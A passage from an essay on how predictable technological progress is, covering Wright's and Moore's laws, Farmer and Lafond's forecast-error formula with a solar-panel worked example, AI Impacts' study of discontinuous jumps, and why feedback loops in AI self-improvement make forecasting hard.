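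People whose job was to recognise dangerous ideas weren't much better at prediction. When inquisitors raided an underground bookshop during the French Enlightenment, they were alarmed by technical treatises on the Trinity but didn't mind the works of Rousseau and Voltaire.

These stories are good evidence that people struggle to foresee the consequences of knowledge, but we can learn little from them about whether knowledge grows at a predictable rate. We also remember them because they are surprising. Some projects do achieve what their planners intended. The Manhattan Project, for example, set out to build an atomic bomb and succeeded in about three years.

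David Edgerton, a historian of technology, argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2007) that historians concentrate on inventions and neglect the things people use. *Rocket science no match for a washing appliance*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, mentions bicycles, horses and spinning wheels, which many people relied on for much of the twentieth century. His publisher, Oxford University Press Canada, mentions corrugated iron, which was cheap, light and easy to use, and so became far more common in poor countries than it had ever been in rich ones. Edgerton also thinks most invention happens far from university laboratories and "under the direct control of users", as American Scientist quotes him.

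If Edgerton is right, a list of famous inventions is a poor measure of how fast technology changes people's lives. His argument is less useful against forecasts of how fast the newest technology will improve, because a new technology can keep improving while older ones remain in wide use. For example, transistors kept getting smaller while millions of people still rode bicycles.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

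Researchers now use "Moore's law" to describe any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. If total production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and the two laws give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate of production changes. If Wright's law describes the real cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them.

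Wright's law and Moore's law have so far been about equally accurate. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a comparison in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction. We would expect this similarity if the production of most technologies grew at a steady rate. The similarity also makes it hard to tell from past costs whether experience or time matters more.

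### How wrong is a trend likely to be?

Farmer and Lafond ran the most thorough test in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They then picked a date in the past, used the six years of data up to that date to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible starting date, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts.

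In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage makes a product 15% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. First, nobody knows the future shocks. If K is the typical size of one year's shock, called the volatility, τ years of shocks have a variance of K²τ. Second, the forecaster has to estimate the average yearly change from only m years of data. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the same mistake affects every year of the forecast, which adds K²τ²/m after τ years. In the simplest case, where one year's shock is unrelated to the next, the total is

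error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Solar panels have a volatility of 0.15. With ten years of data and a forecast for ten years ahead, the variance is

0.15² × (10 + 10² ÷ 10) = 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45.

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67. Because the model uses logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.67, or about two, in either direction. If a panel costs $100 today and its cost has been falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast for its cost in ten years is $37, with about a two-thirds chance that it will be between $19 and $72.

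| Years ahead | Typical error with 10 years of data | Typical error with 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 2.3 |

The real forecasts had squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because unusually fast or slow years tended to cluster. Once Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this, it matched the actual errors well. In the solar example, the adjustment widens the two-thirds range to between $15 and $90.

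The ranges are wide, but about as wide as they should have been, which is evidence against Deutsch's claim about probabilities. Engineers had to create new knowledge to make these technologies cheaper, yet Farmer and Lafond's method gave fairly reliable probabilities for the result. Deutsch could reply that a trend explains nothing, so we have no reason to expect it to continue. Farmer and Lafond agree that nobody yet has a good explanation for why technologies improve at such different rates. Even without one, the method's record over thousands of past forecasts is a reason to trust it for similar technologies.

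Popper also objected that we have only one human history to study. Farnam Street discusses his comparison with a person who watches a single caterpillar and so can't know that it will turn into a butterfly. Farmer and Lafond avoid this problem by studying 53 technologies. They don't need to know what is special about solar panels if trends in many other products have continued in much the same way.

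Their selection makes technology look more predictable than it is. For example, they removed nuclear power because it had not become cheaper, but a forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out. Experts did badly there too, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades. Nearly three-quarters of the technologies they kept were chemicals or metals, which may have little in common with AI.

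Farmer and Lafond also studied only costs. Performance is harder to measure over time because the product changes, as television sets did. How quickly a technology spreads may also be harder to predict than its cost. They noted that if solar power's growth trend continued, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its past trend. In 2024, solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its total energy.

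They found no general tendency for progress to speed up. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress was if anything a little slower than predicted, though they had less data for these.

Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. The cost of reading a human genome fell by more than half in an average year, with a volatility of 0.83. The formula then gives a typical error of about a factor of 40 after ten years. But a factor of 40 is only about four and a half years of progress at that rate, while a factor of two is nearly seven years for solar panels. So forecasters could be badly wrong about how good a fast-improving technology will be on a given date, but only a few years off about when it will reach a given level.

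### How often do technologies jump ahead?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for discontinuities in the history of technology, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed since the previous data point.

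They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. In many cases the earlier data were too sparse to show what the trend was. Ten events clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt;
- the steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the first and second telegraph cables across the Atlantic;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
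- the George Washington Bridge in New York;
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War;
- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental missile;
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) estimates that the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or about 1% over ten years. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the chance for an ordinary technology is probably lower.

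It is hard to know what this implies for AI, because the answer depends heavily on whether we count years or records. Many of the trends cover centuries in which people set few records. Of all the new records in the data, 1.4% were large, clear jumps. If a measure of AI had five new records a year and each had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 50%, instead of the 1% we get by counting years. The 50% figure is probably much too high, because when records fall often, each one usually improves on the last by only a little.

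The study also sets a very high threshold for a technology that is already improving fast. If performance doubles every four months, a sudden eightfold improvement equals only one year of progress. That is far too small to count in the study, but it could still take everyone by surprise.

AI Impacts studied trends in chess programs and image recognition and found no jump of ten years or more in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly that being four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. In image recognition, the famous 2012 system AlexNet was only a few years ahead, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

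Some sudden jumps in one measure come from steady progress in another. Planes improved gradually after 1903, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When they did, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. Missiles made a similar leap in 1957, and Grace thinks someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted it. AI might likewise become much more useful suddenly if steady gains in reliability let it work without supervision.

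For forecasting speed, lasting changes in the rate of progress matter more than single jumps. Grace found at least one fairly sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Printing produced no clear jump in the number of books, but the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

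Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, illustrate Popper's point. Most work only in extreme cold, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out any that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a year later another that worked above 90 degrees. The record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by nearly 6 a year. A forecast based on either the old trend or the best available theory would have been wrong.

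### Why feedback loops are the hardest case

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that the process behind it will stay the same. Farmer and Lafond found some support for this assumption, since their forecasts became more accurate when they used more years of data. Older data from a different process could have made the forecasts worse. They also noted that if the average rate of change drifts, errors can grow much faster than their formula predicts. When AI helps improve AI, the rate is likely to change, and forecasters have to predict how.

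Suppose a technology doubles in a year at first, and its later growth depends on how good it has become:

growth rate = 0.7 × A^ε,

where A is its level compared with the start. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, growth accelerates, and the formula reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (0.7 × ε) years.

| ε | Years to improve a thousandfold | Years to improve a billionfold | Years to infinity |
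|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 18 | 29 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | never |
| −0.05 | 12 | 52 | never |

A small error in ε makes little difference to the thousandfold date but can move the billionfold date by decades. If growth is exponential, though, mistaking a yearly rate of 0.7 for 0.75 moves the billionfold date by only about two years.

With ten years of data, a forecaster probably could not measure ε well and might not know whether the technology was accelerating. If ε were 0.05, the average growth rate would rise from 0.77 in the first five years to 0.95 in the next five, a difference of 0.18. But in Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved this fast had a volatility of about 0.55, enough for chance alone to typically produce a difference of about 0.35 between the two five-year averages.

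Grace found that the size of Royal Navy warships once followed a nearly hyperbolic curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years, which neither curve would have predicted.

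Even a well-measured exponent is not enough if the process changes, as von Foerster's doomsday equation showed when birth rates fell.

Makrehchi suggests using predictability itself to test whether AI is a normal technology. He would treat it as one as long as simple models keep predicting how well AI systems perform. If those models suddenly failed in many fields, he would take that as evidence of something more like a singularity. The test would give useful warning of some kinds of change, but it could miss a feedback loop. A model that predicts performance from computing power and data could remain accurate while AI helped companies increase both faster and faster.

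Farmer and Lafond could estimate how far off their forecasts were likely to be because dozens of technologies had already become cheaper over many years. No technology has yet taken over its own development, so forecasters have no past cases to help them estimate their errors in predicting one that does.
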